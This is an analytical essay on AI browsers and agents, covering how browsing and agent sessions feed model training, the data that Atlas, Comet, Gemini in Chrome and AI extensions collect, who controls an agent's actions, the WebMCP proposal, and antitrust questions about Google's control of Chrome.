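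A recording of someone booking a flight is a series of pages, each with the action the person took on it. In imitation learning, developers train a model to predict those actions. Let *g* be the person's goal, *s* the page at a given step, *h* the earlier steps and *a* the action the person took. Training adjusts the model to raise the sum, over all steps, of

log *p*(*a* | *g*, *s*, *h*)

which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the person's actual choice.

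Ordinary browsing data is poor material for this because it doesn't include the user's goal. When Ana left the first airline's site at the seat map, she might have failed to book a flight or succeeded in checking a price. A history of addresses also leaves out her clicks. A session with an agent is much better because it starts with the goal in the user's own words. It may also show whether the agent succeeded, for instance if Ana accepts the booking or takes over to correct the date.

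Google collects records of the steps its technologies take to complete tasks, and its notice permits it to use them to develop its AI models. When Gemini operates Android apps for someone, it takes screenshots. If a setting called Keep Activity is on, trained reviewers look at the screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services. This is good evidence that Google learns from agents' sessions, but it is not evidence that any company trains agents on recordings of people browsing by themselves.

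### What the terms allow

Atlas users had to opt in to browser memories. OpenAI's servers then summarised pages as the user browsed, with filters meant to exclude data such as bank details, medical records and home addresses. OpenAI deleted the page contents right after summarising them and the summaries within seven days. It stated no time limit for the memories drawn from the summaries, but users could view and archive them, or remove them by deleting the related browsing history. Users on macOS 26 could have their own computer summarise the pages, so the page contents never went to OpenAI.

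A separate setting, "Include web browsing", controlled whether OpenAI could train models on the content people browsed. It was off by default. OpenAI promised not to train on pages that opt out of GPTBot, its web crawler, even if a user turned the setting on.

But pages could still end up in training data through chats. If a user allowed training on ChatGPT conversations, that permission also covered chats in Atlas, including any page contents the user attached through the sidebar. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) confirms that the company trains on ChatGPT conversations unless people opt out. So by default, OpenAI could have trained on an airline's baggage rules if Ana had asked the sidebar to explain them, but not if she had only read them in Atlas herself.

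Since closing Atlas, OpenAI has directed people with requests about their old Atlas data to its Privacy Portal or support staff. Deleting ChatGPT chats does not delete that data.

The ChatGPT extension had 11 million users in early December 2026, less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI declares that the extension handles data including web history, website content, health information and payment information. *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI's June 2026 guide to the version for its coding agent, lists the permissions Chrome may ask users to grant. These include reading and changing all data on all websites, as well as the browsing history from every device where the user is signed in.

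OpenAI says it stores much less than these permissions would allow. It keeps only the browser activity that becomes part of a task, such as text the agent reads, screenshots and the agent's actions. The agent must also ask each time before using the browsing history. The user's ordinary ChatGPT and Codex data controls apply to the task data, which suggests that OpenAI may train on it unless the user has opted out.

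OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends that browser for public pages and the extension for tasks that need an existing login. OpenAI therefore still depends on the extension for much of the data that Srinivas wanted from a browser.

Comet keeps passwords on the user's device. When the user asks its assistant something, the browser sends Perplexity some data, including the open tab and relevant browsing history, according to *Perplexity launches Privacy Snapshot for Comet AI browser*. Terms.Law adds that Perplexity records the browsing history of people who use Comet with a synced account, depending on their settings, and lists improving its AI models as one of its uses of data.

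Gemini in Chrome collects the address and contents of the current tab and of any other tabs the user shares with it, sometimes including content the user can't see. If the user asks it to find a page they visited earlier, it also collects the relevant addresses from their history. When the Keep Activity setting is on, Google saves information from these sites for 18 months unless the user chooses another period, and may use saved activity to train models. It can keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers have seen them. When the setting is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback.

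Google also offers an agent called Gemini Spark, which can work in a cloud browser that holds the user's login cookies. Spark works only when Keep Activity is on, so its users have to accept that Google may train on their activity.

### What researchers found in the traffic

Terms limit what a company may do, but finding out what it collects requires examining the data leaving the browser. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) did this in *Big Help or Big Brother?* for ten AI assistant extensions for Chrome, each with between 30,000 and 4 million installations. They routed the browser's traffic through a program that decrypted and recorded it. They tested each extension on 20 websites, ten of which required a login, and asked it to summarise the page and answer a question about it.

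One extension, Harpa, collected the full page code on all 20 sites, although its store listing said it didn't collect user data. Another, Merlin, also collected what users typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the US tax authority's website, and sent users' queries to Google Analytics.

Perplexity's own extension collected much less. It sent Perplexity only the page's address, and a Perplexity server then fetched the page separately, so the company could not read anything behind a login. Comet can read those pages, but other companies' extensions already could, so Perplexity could have gained this access without building a browser.

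The researchers also tested whether the extensions built profiles. They posed as a rich millennial man from southern California who liked horses. When they stated these facts in searches or chats, four extensions could recall his location, age, gender, wealth and interests. When they only visited ten pages that hinted at the same facts, most of the extensions did no better than with no information. None of the ten extensions monitored scrolling and clicks in the background. This suggests that an extension can learn mostly from what a person types, even if it has access to everything they do. However, the tests predate Atlas, whose browser memories were designed to learn from ordinary browsing.

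Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, ran 15 tests on eight agents, including Comet, ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome. They found 30 problems that people would not have had with the underlying browser. Seven of these were the same problem, counted once for each agent that worked only with models on a company's servers and so had to send page contents off the device.

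Several other tests covered what websites and ad companies learn. Four agents accepted all cookies in at least one test, and four had problems with giving personal information to websites. Comet did neither, and it blocked more tracking code than the other agents. If Ana used Comet instead of Chrome, advertisers might learn less about her trip and Perplexity might learn more.

How much an AI browser reveals to its developer is disputed. For *Perplexity Comet leaks your entire browsing history to their servers*, the blogger shivankaul turned off Comet's assistant and all the browser's privacy and security toggles, then typed in a web address. Comet still sent the address to Perplexity as part of a request for search suggestions, and a newer version did the same in June 2026. The blogger seems to have ties to Brave, a competing browser company, and showed this for only one website. The recording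 is good evidence that Comet sent that address, but it can't show whether Perplexity kept it.

Chat services leak data to advertisers too. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined nine of them, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and found code from 44 outside companies. According to KIberblick's *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (2026), six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps passed on material from conversations, including titles, prompts and screenshots. Some services also had public links to conversations, which let the outside companies read them in full. Ana's questions about Lisbon could reach an advertiser before she opened an airline's website.

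### Data a company can see but not use

The terms make browsing data less valuable for training than its volume suggests. The training setting is off by default, and users will probably leave it off. OpenAI could therefore display every page an Atlas user opened and still have the right to train on very few of them.

A company that owns a browser could change its terms later, or offer users something in return for permission, as Google does with Spark. But users may refuse or leave, and the training setting in Atlas was still off by default when OpenAI closed the browser.

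The restriction hardly matters for personal context, because the assistant can use Ana's travel dates to answer her question without anyone training a model on them. A ban on training also would not prevent the company from using the data for ads. So this objection is strong only against the third use.

### Buying or simulating the recordings

Developers without their own browser can also get recordings of people using websites. Mind2Web, a data set that Xiang Deng and colleagues at Ohio State University released in 2023, contains more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, with the actions that paid crowd workers took to complete them. Unlike a browsing history, each recording comes with a stated goal.

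If a worker earns $20 an hour and takes ten minutes to record a task, each recording costs about $3.33. The hypothetical browser in the previous section cost $40 million a year to run, which would pay for 12 million recordings a year. Checking the recordings and managing the workers would cost extra, but a developer that only wanted recordings would still have little reason to build a browser.

Simulated websites can make even the workers unnecessary. WebArena, released by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023, includes a working shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site that developers can run on their own computers. An agent can try to place the same order thousands of times, and a program can check whether the right order went through. Developers use these results in reinforcement learning to make the agent more likely to repeat successful actions. The agent can find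 methods that no person demonstrated, and the training doesn't require real people's personal data, such as passport numbers.

Neither source is a full substitute for real use. Paid workers aren't spending their own money, so they may not hesitate over a bag fee as Ana did. A simulated airline has only the faults its designers thought to include, while a real one may change its calendar overnight or reject a foreign phone number. When a real user takes over from an agent, the correction also shows the step where the agent went wrong. But developers can collect such corrections through an extension or a cloud browser, if users allow it, so they need many people to use the agent, regardless of who owns the browser.

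Data from paid workers and simulations can teach an agent how to book a flight to Lisbon, but it is no help for context and advertising, which depend on knowing that a particular user is going there.

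## Control over what an agent can do

An assistant that knows about Ana's trip to Lisbon can suggest a suit bag. To order one for her, it must also be able to search a shop, fill a basket and pay. The third argument for owning a browser is that the owner decides which of these actions an agent can take.

### The action surface

Four parties limit an agent's action surface, the set of things it can do in the browser. The website offers certain actions to Ana's account (*W*), the browser owner lets the agent's software perform certain actions (*B*), the agent developer permits some of them under its own rules (*D*), and Ana approves some of them (*U*). The agent can perform only the actions that are in all four sets:

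*A* = *W* ∩ *B* ∩ *D* ∩ *U*

Suppose the shop has a button that deletes a customer's account. An agent working through an extension can press it if Chrome passes the click to the page, the developer hasn't blocked the shop, and Ana has approved. The shop, Chrome, the developer and Ana can each prevent the agent from pressing the button, and the other three can't override that. An extension developer controls only *D*, while a company that makes both the browser and the agent controls both *B* and *D*.

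Ana often approves much more than she realises. OpenAI's Codex extension asks for permission for each website, so when she lets it use a shop's website to buy a bag, she may also be letting it use any delete button on that site.

### What the browser owner decides

The browser's owner has the most basic form of control, which is deciding which agents can run. Google builds Gemini into Chrome and sets the rules for everyone else's extensions. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, a Chrome permission named "debugger" allows Claude to control the browser. Google created this permission for programmers who test web pages, but agent developers now use it too. Without it, Claude could still run scripts that imitate clicks, but websites can tell these clicks from real ones. Google could therefore make a rival's agent much worse by changing this permission.

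The browser owner also decides what an agent can read. Extensions can't read Chrome's own settings pages, for example, and OpenAI tells Codex users to turn on a separate Chrome setting before uploading a file from their computer. Google's agent can sign in with passwords from Chrome's password manager if the user agrees. Extensions can't read those passwords, though they can work in any session that is already open.

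The agent's developer mostly decides when the user has to confirm an action. Chrome shows its permission prompt when the user installs the extension, and after that the developer's own rules apply. Codex users can allow a site for one chat, allow it permanently or refuse. They can also turn off these prompts for all websites. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes an automatic mode that shows fewer prompts and runs safety checks in the background. It also describes a mode that skips all approvals and has no checks on Claude's actions. On some websites Claude needs approval for every action.

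The browser also sends websites the user-agent string, so its owner decides whether that string distinguishes an agent from a person. This is at issue in a dispute over Comet. Finally, the owner can build in a standard for shopping or payment. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, and Google announced its Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026. A shop that supports only one of these may be easier to buy from in one company's browser than in another's.

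### One purchase by four routes

Ana asks an agent to find a suit bag for under €70 that will arrive by Thursday, and to buy it from a shop where she has an account. The table shows who controls each step.

| Step | Developer's own browser | Extension in Chrome | Cloud browser | Direct connection to the shop's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the agent run | Developer | Google, through its rules for extensions | Developer | Shop |
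| Reading the product details | Developer | Developer, within the permissions Google offers | Developer | Shop, which chooses what to send |
| Keeping Ana signed in | Developer's browser, on her computer | Chrome, on her computer | Developer's server | Shop, which can issue an access token |
| Asking Ana to approve | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, though the shop can add a check |
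| Identifying the agent | Developer | Google, through Chrome's user-agent string | Developer | Shop, which can make agents register |
| Taking the order | Shop | Shop | Shop | Shop |

The developer can change any step in its own browser before the order reaches the shop. It could make the browser hold every payment until Ana presses a key. But Ana first has to install this browser and sign in to the shop there.

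The extension saves her that work because she is already signed in to the shop in Chrome. The extension's developer can still make the agent stop before paying, but can't change how Chrome stores her session or delivers the click.

With a cloud browser, the company that makes Ana's usual browser has no part in the purchase. The developer controls the browser completely, as it would if Ana had installed the developer's own browser, and the agent can keep working after she closes her laptop. However, she has to sign in again on the developer's server, and the shop may be suspicious of a customer who appears to be in a data centre.

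With a direct connection, the agent exchanges data with the shop's software instead of using its web page. It sends a search, receives a list of products and prices, and returns a product number and an address. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, it can pay with a token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount, so it never handles Ana's card number. The developer depends on the shop, because the shop decides whether to offer a connection, which agents can use it and which products they see.

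Whichever route the agent takes, the shop can refuse the order and Ana's bank can refuse the payment.

Agents don't often get as far as paying. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026) reproduces HUMAN Security's figures for June 2026, in which 79% of agents' visits were to product and search pages and 2.3% were to checkout and payment pages. Most of what agents do in shops is therefore still reading and comparing. The low checkout figure doesn't mean that they fail at checkout, since people also look at many products for each one they buy.

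### The OpenAI Web Layer

Atlas is the best example of what a developer can do with its own browser. entropytown's *Why Is Everyone Building an AI Browser?* (2025) summarises an OpenAI engineering post on how the company separated Atlas's interface from Chromium. Chromium ran in one process, and the windows, buttons and chat panel ran in another. OpenAI called this arrangement the OpenAI Web Layer, or OWL. The interface could appear before Chromium had finished starting, and it kept running if a page crashed.

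OWL also let OpenAI send the agent's clicks and keystrokes straight to the renderer, the part of Chromium that draws a page and runs its scripts. Normally a keystroke passes through the main browser process first, where it might close a tab or open the settings. A keystroke sent straight to the renderer affects only the page, so an agent tricked by a malicious page would have fewer ways to do harm.

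The agent could also work with temporary storage that Atlas discarded afterwards. This storage started with no cookies, so Ana could have the agent compare suit bags without giving it access to her email account. To have it buy one, she would have to sign in to the shop or let it use her normal session.

An extension can't fully reproduce either feature. It can send clicks through the debugger permission, but Google decides how Chrome handles them. It also runs in the user's existing profile, with the user's cookies. The closest it can get to temporary storage is an Incognito window, if the user allows the extension to run there.

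OWL did not solve prompt injection, as entropytown points out. Entropytown also found no sign in OpenAI's product announcement of stricter rules for particular sites, such as always requiring confirmation at a bank. Owning the browser gave OpenAI only the opportunity to add such rules to Atlas.

When OpenAI closed Atlas, it kept three ways for ChatGPT to use the web: a browser inside the ChatGPT app, a cloud browser for agents and a browser extension (BGR, *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, 2026). The built-in browser can fill in saved passwords and handle security keys. According to OpenAI, the extension runs in browsers including Edge, Brave and Opera, which other companies own.

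OpenAI therefore still has two browsers in which it can make nearly all the decisions described above, but it gave up that control in the browser where people do most of their browsing and are already signed in. James Sun of OpenAI said that asking people to change browsers had been much harder than adding features to the ones they used. He also said that the company's strengths were in models and agents rather than in building a browser. OpenAI stopped trying after less than ten months, though it would have had a strong reason to continue if control over the user's main browser had been essential to its agents.

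### Letting websites offer actions

An agent in any of these browsers still has to work out which button does what. WebMCP, a proposed web standard, would let the website tell it. The name comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and which lets a company offer functions of its software to AI models through a server. WebMCP does something similar inside an open web page. If Ana's shop adopted it, a purchase would begin like this:

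1. The shop's page registers a tool, perhaps named "add_to_basket", with a description and a list of the inputs it needs, such as a product number and a quantity.
2. The browser adds the tool to its list for that page and shows the list to the agent.
3. The agent picks the tool and supplies the inputs.
4. The browser runs the shop's own code in the page, where Ana is already signed in, and returns the result to the agent.

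Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* contrasts this with actuation, in which an agent imitates a person's clicks and typing. Actuation takes many steps, and the agent can misread the page at each one.

Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) explains that when a site offers tools through WebMCP, an agent can still use the site's other controls. If a shop offers a search tool but no tool for deleting accounts, the search tool makes searching easier, but the agent can still click the delete button.

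The tools also leave open when the agent should check with the user. A site can mark a tool as read-only, meaning it changes nothing, so the agent can use it without asking permission. But *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reports that the draft doesn't yet define how a tool would pause to consult the user, and that the group writing it is still discussing consent. A dishonest shop could also mark a purchase as read-only. The draft states that there is "no guarantee" a tool does what its description claims, in a passage that hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes from Apple's response.

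Microsoft and Google proposed WebMCP in 2025, and the agents in their own browsers, Edge and Chrome, would be two of its main users. The companies are developing it in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body. It is still a draft and is not on the W3C's standards track. An unofficial guide, *WebMCP*, listed trials in Chrome and Edge, an experimental version in Brave and support in the ChatGPT desktop app as of 5 November 2026.

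OpenAI has been recruiting websites through its *WebMCP Challenge*, a competition that closed in September 2026 and offered $3,000 to each of the ten best entries. Google Chrome, Shopify, Cloudflare and others offered further prizes. Shopify sells software to shops, so it gains if agents can easily buy from those shops. Amazon, which sells ads beside its own products, has gone to court to keep Comet's shopping agent off its site. Nabors thinks retailers like Amazon want to keep control of the purchase so that they can suggest extra products and show ads.

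Apple opposes the proposal. Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, quotes the Safari team's view that an agent is "in effect, assistive technology", like a screen reader, and should operate a site as its user would. If an agent can't find the "Buy" button, the button probably has a poor label, and a blind customer may not find it either. A better label would help both, while a separate tool would help only the agent. Gustafson, in *WebMCP Should Prioritize People over Agents*, suggests a compromise in which the browser creates the tool from a form's existing labels, and the site adds instructions for agents only where those labels aren't enough.

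Dominic Farolino, who works on WebMCP at Google, answered a similar objection from some members of the W3C's architecture group. Farolino (2026) cites tests by independent developers in which WebMCP was four to five times faster than operating the page and used between an eighth and a third as many tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for). But these tests didn't compare WebMCP with the better-labelled pages that Apple recommends.

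His comparison with Apple's own products is more persuasive. Mac apps are known for good accessibility, yet Siri operates them only through App Intents, a system in which each app declares the actions it offers. If good labels were enough for an agent, Apple would have needed App Intents less. Apple could answer that a Mac user chooses which apps to install, whereas a browser meets tools from any site the user opens.

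Mozilla supports the version of WebMCP in which sites register tools with code. Every browser owner can decide whether to support WebMCP at all, and Apple's decision matters especially on the iPhone, where most people keep Safari as their browser.

### Agents that don't need the user's browser

entropytown argues that only a browser the developer controls can put AI next to everything the user does. Two kinds of agent cast doubt on this.

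In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI made Dots available to more subscribers on 2 December, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that Meta's competing agent, Muse, can also reach people's email, logins and calendars.

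When Ana connects her email account to such an agent, the email provider typically gives it a limited access token, which might let the agent read and send messages but not change her password. The provider sets the limits that a browser owner would otherwise set, and it can cancel the token. OpenAI gets access to her email without owning her browser or asking Google for an extension permission, although OpenAI still depends on Google if she uses Gmail.

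Computer-use agents work at the level of the operating system. They look at screenshots of the whole screen and control the mouse and keyboard, so they can use Safari, a spreadsheet or a shop's desktop app. On a Mac, the user has to grant such an agent permission to record the screen and control other programs, and Apple decides what those permissions allow. The agent can get in the user's way. Neowin's *OpenAI Codex can now work directly in Chrome on macOS and Windows* notes that the Codex extension, unlike computer use, works in Chrome without taking over the user's browser.

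An agent can do a lot even if its developer does not own a browser, but the developer then depends on app makers or the owner of the operating system.

### Why agents still need a browser

Each Dot has its own browser, running on a cloud computer, even though it can connect to thousands of apps. It has one because most websites are built for people and offer agents no other way in. Philippe Le Hegaret, who leads technical strategy at the W3C, writes that a year ago most people expected agents to bypass the browser and use direct connections. He now thinks MCP connections are unlikely ever to be as numerous as websites. The browser also already provides a way to sign in, keeps sites isolated from each other, and lets a person step in when something goes wrong.

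The startup nekuda, which makes payment software for AI agents, tried ChatGPT's built-in browser on a hotel search soon after the browser's release in July 2026. According to nekuda's *The Agentic Web Summer*, ChatGPT compared rooms in New York on Booking.com, Hotels.com and Expedia without needing a special connection to any of them, but it took almost five minutes. At one point Booking.com's search box changed the destination to "New York State Zoo", and the agent had to correct it. The same room cost $924 on one site and $1,070 on another, and the agent warned that the lower price might leave out taxes. This was a single test by a company with a stake in agent shopping, but it shows why developers want a browser and why they would also like something faster.

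The argument from the number of websites is somewhat overstated, because people spend much of their time on a few of them. Connections to Ana's email, calendar and favourite shops might cover most of what she wants done.

The browser matters most for sites that offer no connection for agents. Small organisations may never build one. The school whose lottery form Google's Jacob Bank filled in with auto browse is a likely example. Some large companies could build one but would rather not, because they want customers to see their pages and ads. An agent can still try to use both kinds of site through a browser.

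In June 2026, almost two thirds of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security identified came from two browsers owned by agent developers, Comet (47.6%) and Atlas (16.5%), although few people used either. Claude accounted for 20.8% and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent for 7.0%. HUMAN could count only visits to websites it monitors, so the figures exclude work that agents did through direct connections. They also predate both Dots and the closure of Atlas.

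An agent needs a browser because direct connections are scarce, but that doesn't mean its developer has to own the browser people use every day. A cloud browser or an extension can also open the school's form. The user's own browser has an advantage mainly when the task needs a session already open there. OpenAI likewise advises using the Chrome extension for tasks that need an existing login, and adds that Codex can use a dedicated plugin instead where a service has one.

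## What control of the browser means for competition

ChatGPT and Claude work in Chrome as extensions, alongside Google's own agent, Gemini. Google decides what extensions can do, so it could make its competitors' agents slower or less capable and hope their users switch to Gemini. This would be foreclosure, which means denying or worsening a rival's access to customers or to something it needs to compete.

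Competition authorities usually break a foreclosure claim into three questions, for instance when a company wants to buy a supplier that its competitors also use.

1. Can the company disadvantage its rivals?
2. Would it gain by doing so?
3. Would users be harmed?

The claim succeeds only if all three answers are yes.

### What Google could do to a rival's extension

Google reviews extensions before it lists them in the Chrome Web Store, and it decides which permissions exist and how Chrome warns users about them. It could withdraw the debugger permission that Claude relies on. It could also hurt a rival with smaller changes, such as a more alarming warning at installation, a short delay before each click or slow approval of updates. None of these changes would affect Gemini, because it is part of Chrome.

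Ad blockers have already lost abilities through a change of this kind. They used to hold each request a page made while they decided whether to stop it. Under Manifest V3, Chrome's newer rules for extensions, they instead give Chrome a list of what to block, and Chrome does the blocking. Google phased out extensions written for the old rules in 2024 and 2025, and the popular blocker uBlock Origin stopped working in Chrome. Its developer now offers Chrome users a less capable version. Google said the change made extensions safer, more private and faster. That is plausible, since the old method let an extension intercept everything a person loaded, though Google also earns most of its money from ads.

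Changes like this can spread beyond Chrome. Google writes more than 90% of the code changes to Chromium, and browsers such as Edge, Brave and Comet take in those changes when they update. Their developers can restore something Google has removed, as Brave did for a few of the older ad blockers, but they may have to repair it each time Google alters the surrounding code.

Chromium also lacks some features that Chrome users rely on. In March 2021 Google stopped other Chromium browsers from using Chrome Sync, which copies bookmarks and passwords between a person's devices, saying it had intended the service only for its own browser. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, lists price tracking, translation and automatic updates among the Chrome functions that depend on Google's private interfaces. A company that bases its browser on Chromium has to build or buy its own versions of these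 features.

The ad blockers and the browsers that lost Chrome Sync were not AI agents, but Google has also kept rival AI assistants from using functions that Gemini uses on Android, its phone operating system. One of these functions, Computer Control, lets an assistant operate other apps in a hidden window while the user does something else. Google reserves it for its own services, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026). This is the regulator's description, and the proceeding set out what Google must do in future without judging whether it had broken the law.

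Chrome is more open than that, since Claude and ChatGPT can both click and type in it. If Google restricted these assistants, OpenAI could send users to its own browsers or to its extension in Edge, but most users would have to sign in to their sites again.

### When degrading a rival pays

Suppose a browser owner makes a rival's extension worse. A share *d* of the extension's users move to the owner's agent, and each is worth *m* a year to the owner. Another share *l* leave the browser altogether, and the owner loses *v* a year on each of them. Degrading the rival pays if

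*d* × *m* > *l* × *v*

The table shows this calculation for three kinds of restriction. All the numbers are hypothetical. The extension has 10 million users, *m* is $20 and *v* is $60.

| What the owner does | *d* | *l* | Gain per year | Loss per year | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a short delay to each click | 4% | 0.2% | $8 million | $1.2 million | +$6.8 million |
| Withdraws the permission the agent uses to click | 15% | 3% | $30 million | $18 million | +$12 million |
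| Bans the extension | 30% | 12% | $60 million | $72 million | −$12 million |

In this example, the ban wins the most users for the owner's agent but still loses money, because people know the browser's owner took their extension away and some of them switch browsers. If the rival agent is merely slow, they are more likely to blame its developer. A mild restriction can therefore be profitable when a ban would not, and it is also harder for a regulator to detect.

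The result is sensitive to *v*. Suppose the people who leave keep using the owner's search engine in their new browser, and the owner pays that browser a third of the search revenue. The owner then loses only $20 a year on each of them. Its total loss from users leaving falls to $24 million, and the ban makes a net profit of $36 million.

The condition leaves out legal risk, which can easily outweigh gains this small. A 1% chance of a $680 million fine would cancel the profit from slowing the clicks. It also leaves out later effects. In the search market, Mehta found that rivals with fewer users had less data, which made their results worse and drove more users away. Agent developers might face a similar problem if they lost users' corrections, although paid workers and simulated websites could replace some of that data.

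### Google's incentives

Google could lose searches as well as Gemini subscriptions, because people who ask ChatGPT a question may not search for the answer. Eddy Cue of Apple testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and thought chatbots might be the reason. But Mehta found that Google's own AI summaries had raised its US searches by 1.5% to 2%, and that people rarely used chatbots for the commercial questions that bring in ad revenue. An agent that shops for its user could take over some of those questions too. That would raise *m*, since each person who moved to Gemini would also bring back searches on which Google can sell ads.

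At present *d* is probably low, because auto browse is open only to paying subscribers. Many people who lost a rival's extension would have to start paying Google to replace it. Google would have more reason to restrict rivals if it made auto browse free everywhere.

The cost to Google of losing a Chrome user depends on which browser that person moves to. Someone who moves to Edge will probably search with Bing, so Google would lose the search revenue. Someone who moves to Safari will usually keep searching with Google, but Google then has to pay Apple a share of the revenue.

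Google also benefits from having popular extensions in Chrome. A person who can use ChatGPT there has less reason to install a browser from OpenAI. While Atlas existed, restricting the extension would have given Mac users a reason to try it. OpenAI has had no such browser to offer them since August 2026, so *l* may be lower than it was. This is an inference, because nobody outside Google can measure *d* or *l* for Chrome. The condition can hold or fail depending on the values chosen, so the argument that Google would gain from restricting rivals is much weaker than the argument that it could restrict them.

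### Whether users would be worse off

In the second row of the table, the owner withdraws the permission. Suppose the 1.5 million people who move to the owner's agent each valued their old agent at $30 a year more than the new one, and the 8.2 million who keep the damaged extension each lose $10 of usefulness a year. Together they lose $127 million a year, while the owner gains $12 million. These numbers are also invented, but the example shows that a restriction can be barely profitable for the owner and still do a lot of harm.

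A company can also win users by making its own agent better. Gemini can use the passwords saved in Chrome, and it needs no installation. Ana, booking her flight to Lisbon, might well prefer that to an extension that stops at every login page. Rivals may still lose users, but nobody's agent has become worse. A rule that forbade Google to integrate Gemini with Chrome would take something useful away from her.

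The hard cases are those where Google improves Gemini with something it could share with other developers but doesn't. For example, Google could let other developers' agents fill in saved passwords with the user's consent. Opening the password manager to every extension would be dangerous, so safety may be a real reason to refuse, but refusing also gives Gemini an advantage over competing agents.

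In the search case, the Justice Department asked Judge Mehta to stop Google from favouring Gemini in Chrome, and he refused. He pointed out that AI companies commonly build their AI into their own products. Meta puts its AI in Instagram and WhatsApp, xAI puts Grok in X, Microsoft puts Copilot in Edge, and Perplexity had just launched a browser around its own answer engine. He found the AI market "highly competitive", with many new entrants and plenty of capital, and thought a ban would put only Google at a disadvantage.

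The comparison with Perplexity is weak because Chrome carries about two thirds of web traffic, while almost nobody has to go through Comet to reach a customer. Mehta accepted that conduct can be lawful for a small company but illegal for a dominant one. But the plaintiffs never claimed that Google broke the law by setting its own search engine as the default in its own products, so he had no violation to remedy. His refusal doesn't settle whether a future case about Chrome and agents could succeed.

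His finding about competition is also about AI products in general. He based it on OpenAI's estimate that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market in December 2024, against 7% for Gemini, and on deals smaller companies had made. Perplexity, for example, had persuaded Motorola to preload its app on new phones, though not on the home screen. This is good evidence that people can reach a chatbot without Google's help, but weaker evidence about agents that work in a logged-in session, where the browser matters more.

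The harm is also limited because people can use several assistants at once. Ana could ask Claude to compare suit bags and have Gemini buy one. Google gains less from being first in the browser if she opens another assistant whenever it does the job better. But she may not bother to, which is why defaults are valuable.

Chromium also makes it cheap to build a competing browser. If Google treated extensions badly enough, their developers could offer users another browser within months. Persuading people to switch is harder, as OpenAI found. A new browser protects users only to the extent that they are willing to leave Chrome, so a low *l* both makes foreclosure more profitable and makes new browsers a weaker check on it.

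### The search judgment

The Justice Department wanted Google to sell Chrome and Chromium together, so the buyer would also have controlled the code that most other browsers depend on. Mehta rejected this in September 2025. He could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to its illegal contracts to justify breaking up the company, because Google had kept its monopoly partly by lawful means, including having the best search engine. Google had also not used Chrome to impose those contracts. He called a sale "incredibly messy and highly risky" because Chrome relies on Google's staff and servers for sign-in, data storage and security, and he also worried that it could damage Chromium.

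The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) instead regulates Google's contracts in the United States. It covers Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and Google's generative AI products, including Gemini. Mehta entered the judgment on 5 December 2025, and it took effect in February 2026 with a term of six years.

Google can no longer require phone makers to install any of these products to license its app store or other apps. A phone maker can now license the app store and preload Comet instead of Chrome. Google can still pay for Chrome to be on the phone, but it can't make that payment depend on the maker also installing Gemini. It also can't pay phone makers or mobile carriers to keep out rival browsers or AI products.

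Agreements to distribute these products, or to make Google's search engine or AI the default, can last no more than one year. Apple and other browser makers must also be free to promote competing services. Google could still be the default in Safari for another twenty years if it won every renewal. But competitors now get a chance to bid each year, while under the 2016 agreement with Apple they might have had to wait a decade.

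Google and the Justice Department disagreed about which AI products the judgment should cover. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that Mehta limited it to products with question answering on a wide variety of topics "among [their] principal functions", because he wanted to leave out AI features in products such as Google Photos and Gmail. Gemini clearly qualifies. A separate Google agent that only filled in forms and clicked buttons might not, though no court has had to decide this.

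The judgment's contract rules don't limit what Google can do inside Chrome. Google may keep its own search engine and Gemini as the defaults there, and none of the prohibitions mentions Chrome's rules for extensions. Mehta also declined to make Google show users a choice of search engines. He noted that choice screens on Android phones in Europe had hardly changed Google's market share since 2020.

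The judgment may help AI developers more through search data than through access to browsers. Google has to give approved competitors some data from its search index and some records of how people use its results. For five years it must also supply them with search results, which they can use to answer up to 40% of their US queries in the first year and a declining share after that. AI companies can apply if they plan to compete in search or search advertising, and Mehta expected OpenAI to stay approved easily. A developer with this data could build a better assistant without owning a browser.

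That help has been slow to arrive. In May 2026 Google still did not have to share anything, because the committee overseeing the process had not set the licence terms or privacy safeguards, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has since objected that the government's plans for carrying out the remedies go beyond what the court intended.

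### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. Press reports do not make clear whether the government still wants Google to sell Chrome. The Justice Department and the states filed their notices of appeal in February 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) described the ruling as one in which Google escaped a sale. In July, MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026) reported that they were asking for "harsher remedies".

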